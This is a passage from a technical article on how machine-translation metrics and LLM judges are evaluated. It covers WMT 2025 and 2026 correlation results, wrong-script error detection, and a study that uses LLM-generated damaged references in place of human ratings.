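The untrained metrics need good references to do well. Human raters placed the reference alone at the top in five language pairs and ranked several systems above it in three others. The system scores of YiSi-1, chrF and BERTScore were about 0.15 lower in the second group than in the first. COMET-22 scored 0.043 lower, while several LLM judges that don't read the reference scored 0.14 to 0.20 higher. With only eight language pairs, other differences between the languages may contribute.

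Sentinel-cand is a control metric that scores a translation without using the source or the reference, so it can't check whether the translation is correct. It still ranked individual translations slightly better than GPT-4.1 or COMETKiwi did. A trained metric can evidently do fairly well on segments by judging only how a text reads. This could also allow a universal translation, the same text given for every source, to get a high score.

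Some translation systems in 2025 also wrote in the wrong language, dialect or script, an error that older ratings rarely contain. Lavie and colleagues measured how well each scorer identified disastrous translations, using F1, which counts both misses and false alarms. On English to Serbian, where some systems used the Latin alphabet when the task required Cyrillic, a second human rater reached 86%, GPT-4.1 74%, BERTScore 50% and COMET-22 42%. On English to Bhojpuri, the figures were 78%, 39%, 51% and 30%, in the same order.

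These results don't separate the effect of the synthetic stage from that of fine-tuning. COMET-22 was trained only on human ratings, while Juraska and colleagues added a small share of synthetic examples to MetricX-25's training data. The two scored alike on segments and close together on systems, so the weakness isn't limited to metrics trained on synthetic data. We can't tell from the competition's entries whether more or better synthetic data would have reduced it.

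### The 2026 results

By 2026 the LLM judges had also taken the lead on single translations. *Hy-MT3* (2026), the Tencent Hunyuan team's paper on its translation models, reprints part of that year's WMT ranking. The segment measure had changed to a correlation between differences in scores, so its values can't be compared with the 2025 values.

| Scorer | Segments | Systems | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
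| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0.736 | 0.924 | 0.830 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.735 | 0.920 | 0.828 |
| chrF | 0.601 | 0.890 | 0.746 |
| COMET-22 | 0.610 | 0.862 | 0.736 |
| GEMBA with Llama 3.3, 70 billion | 0.510 | 0.884 | 0.697 |
| xCOMET, largest | 0.540 | 0.822 | 0.681 |
| BERTScore | 0.496 | 0.858 | 0.677 |

The two LLM judges beat every reference-based metric in the table, although they read no reference. COMET-22 moved back ahead of BERTScore, reversing the unusual order of 2025, but chrF still scored slightly higher than COMET-22 on average. Tencent's selection leaves out MetricX, so it doesn't show how the strongest trained regressors did. The LLM judge built on Llama 3.3 trailed chrF, so using an LLM doesn't guarantee a good judge. The organizers titled their findings *Compact Open Models are Competitive Quality Evaluators*, according to Machine Translate's listing of the conference programme,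 so the advantage may not be limited to the largest commercial models.

Tencent's team also compared its LLM judge with ten professional annotators on 651 translations between Chinese and English. The annotators' scores for the same translation had an average standard deviation of 15.6 points out of 100, against 3.3 for ten runs of the judge. Experts then revised the annotators' scores and averaged them into a standard. The judge agreed with this standard on 59.9% of pairs and the average annotator on 54.7%, even though the standard came from the annotators' own scores. The judge's consistency is weak evidence of accuracy, since it could repeat the same mistake in every run, but its higher agreement with the standard suggests that a good LLM judge can be a better guide than one person's rating. Single ratings make up most of the training data for BLEURT and COMET.

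### Answers, summaries and tests without raters

In earlier tests outside translation, BLEURT matched BERTScore on descriptions of data and beat it on dialogue. *LLM as a Meta-Judge* (Eigler, Libovický and Hurych, 2026) tested BLEURT, COMET, BERTScore and four older metrics on question answering, news summaries and translation, using several settings for each metric.

chrF gave reliable results throughout and often matched or beat the learned metrics. BLEU did badly, with low or even negative correlations, and longer word sequences made it worse. The learned metrics' training on translation ratings thus gave them no dependable advantage over counting shared characters. One likely reason is that a short answer is often right or wrong because of a single name, and an overlap in characters survives the changing word endings of languages such as Czech. The comparison doesn't show whether BLEURT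 would have done better or worse without its synthetic data or its ratings.

The main aim of Eigler and colleagues was to find out whether artificial data could replace human ratings in such tests. Their method reverses the role of synthetic pairs in BLEURT. An LLM rewrites each reference at one of six levels of damage, from a harmless paraphrase (level 0) to severe invention (level 5). A good metric should give lower scores to higher levels, so its synthetic result is the Spearman correlation between its scores and the negated levels. If *r*_syn lists these results for all the metrics and *r*_hum lists their correlations with human ratings, then

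$$MC = \rho(r_{\text{hum}}, r_{\text{syn}})$$

is the meta-correlation, which measures whether the two tests rank the metrics in the same order. Suppose four metrics correlate with people at 0.50, 0.40, 0.30 and 0.20, and with the damage levels at 0.90, 0.70, 0.80 and 0.60. The two middle metrics change places, and the meta-correlation is 0.8. The synthetic figures are far higher than the human ones, but only the order counts.

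Eigler and colleagues used three open LLMs to create the damage, each prompted with and without examples. The table shows the range over these six set-ups.

| Test | Task | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUS-QA, Czech | question answering | 0.777 | 0.956 |
| CUS-QA, Slovak | question answering | 0.774 | 0.955 |
| CUS-QA, Ukrainian | question answering | 0.605 | 0.821 |
| MOCHA, English | question answering | 0.211 | 0.872 |
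| WMT 2024, Czech to Ukrainian | translation | 0.794 | 0.945 |
| WMT 2024, English to Czech | translation | 0.276 | 0.491 |
| WMT 2024, English to Icelandic | translation | 0.269 | 0.513 |

The method works well for Czech and Slovak answers. The high figures for Czech to Ukrainian are partly accidental. ROUGE's standard program discards Cyrillic letters, so ROUGE scored so poorly that it came last in both tests. Without this effect, the figures for translation out of English never exceeded 0.55. On summaries, they ranged from 0.04 for one set-up with Llama 3.3 to 0.83 for Qwen 3 with examples.

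For translation, artificial damage can't yet replace human ratings as the test of a metric. English-to-Czech systems are now good, so metrics have to detect small differences, whereas the artificial damage ranges up to invented content. For question answering, it is a reasonable substitute in some languages, but a user can't tell in advance which ones, or which LLM to use. Qwen 3 was the best choice for MOCHA and one of the worst for English to Icelandic. Eigler and colleagues found the results stable across five prompt wordings, but they tested this only on the Czech answers, where the method already worked best. They accept that a new task may still need a small set of human ratings to check the artificial ones.

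Artificially damaged text is more useful for finding specific faults in a metric. *FiRE* (2026) describes datasets in which people or scripts insert one type of error into a correct translation to show how a metric responds to it. *XQ-MEval* (2026) applies a similar idea across languages, using artificial translations of controlled quality. Nine metrics gave different scores to translations of the same quality in different languages, so averaging a metric's scores over languages can rank systems wrongly. Adjusting the score distributions to match across languages made the averages fairer.

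Such tests could also overstate how well some of these metrics work. Eigler and colleagues worry mainly about an LLM judge that scores damage written by the same LLM. A milder version of the problem could affect BLEURT and SEScore, which were trained on sentences that a program had deliberately damaged. They may recognize such damage better than the mistakes real systems make.
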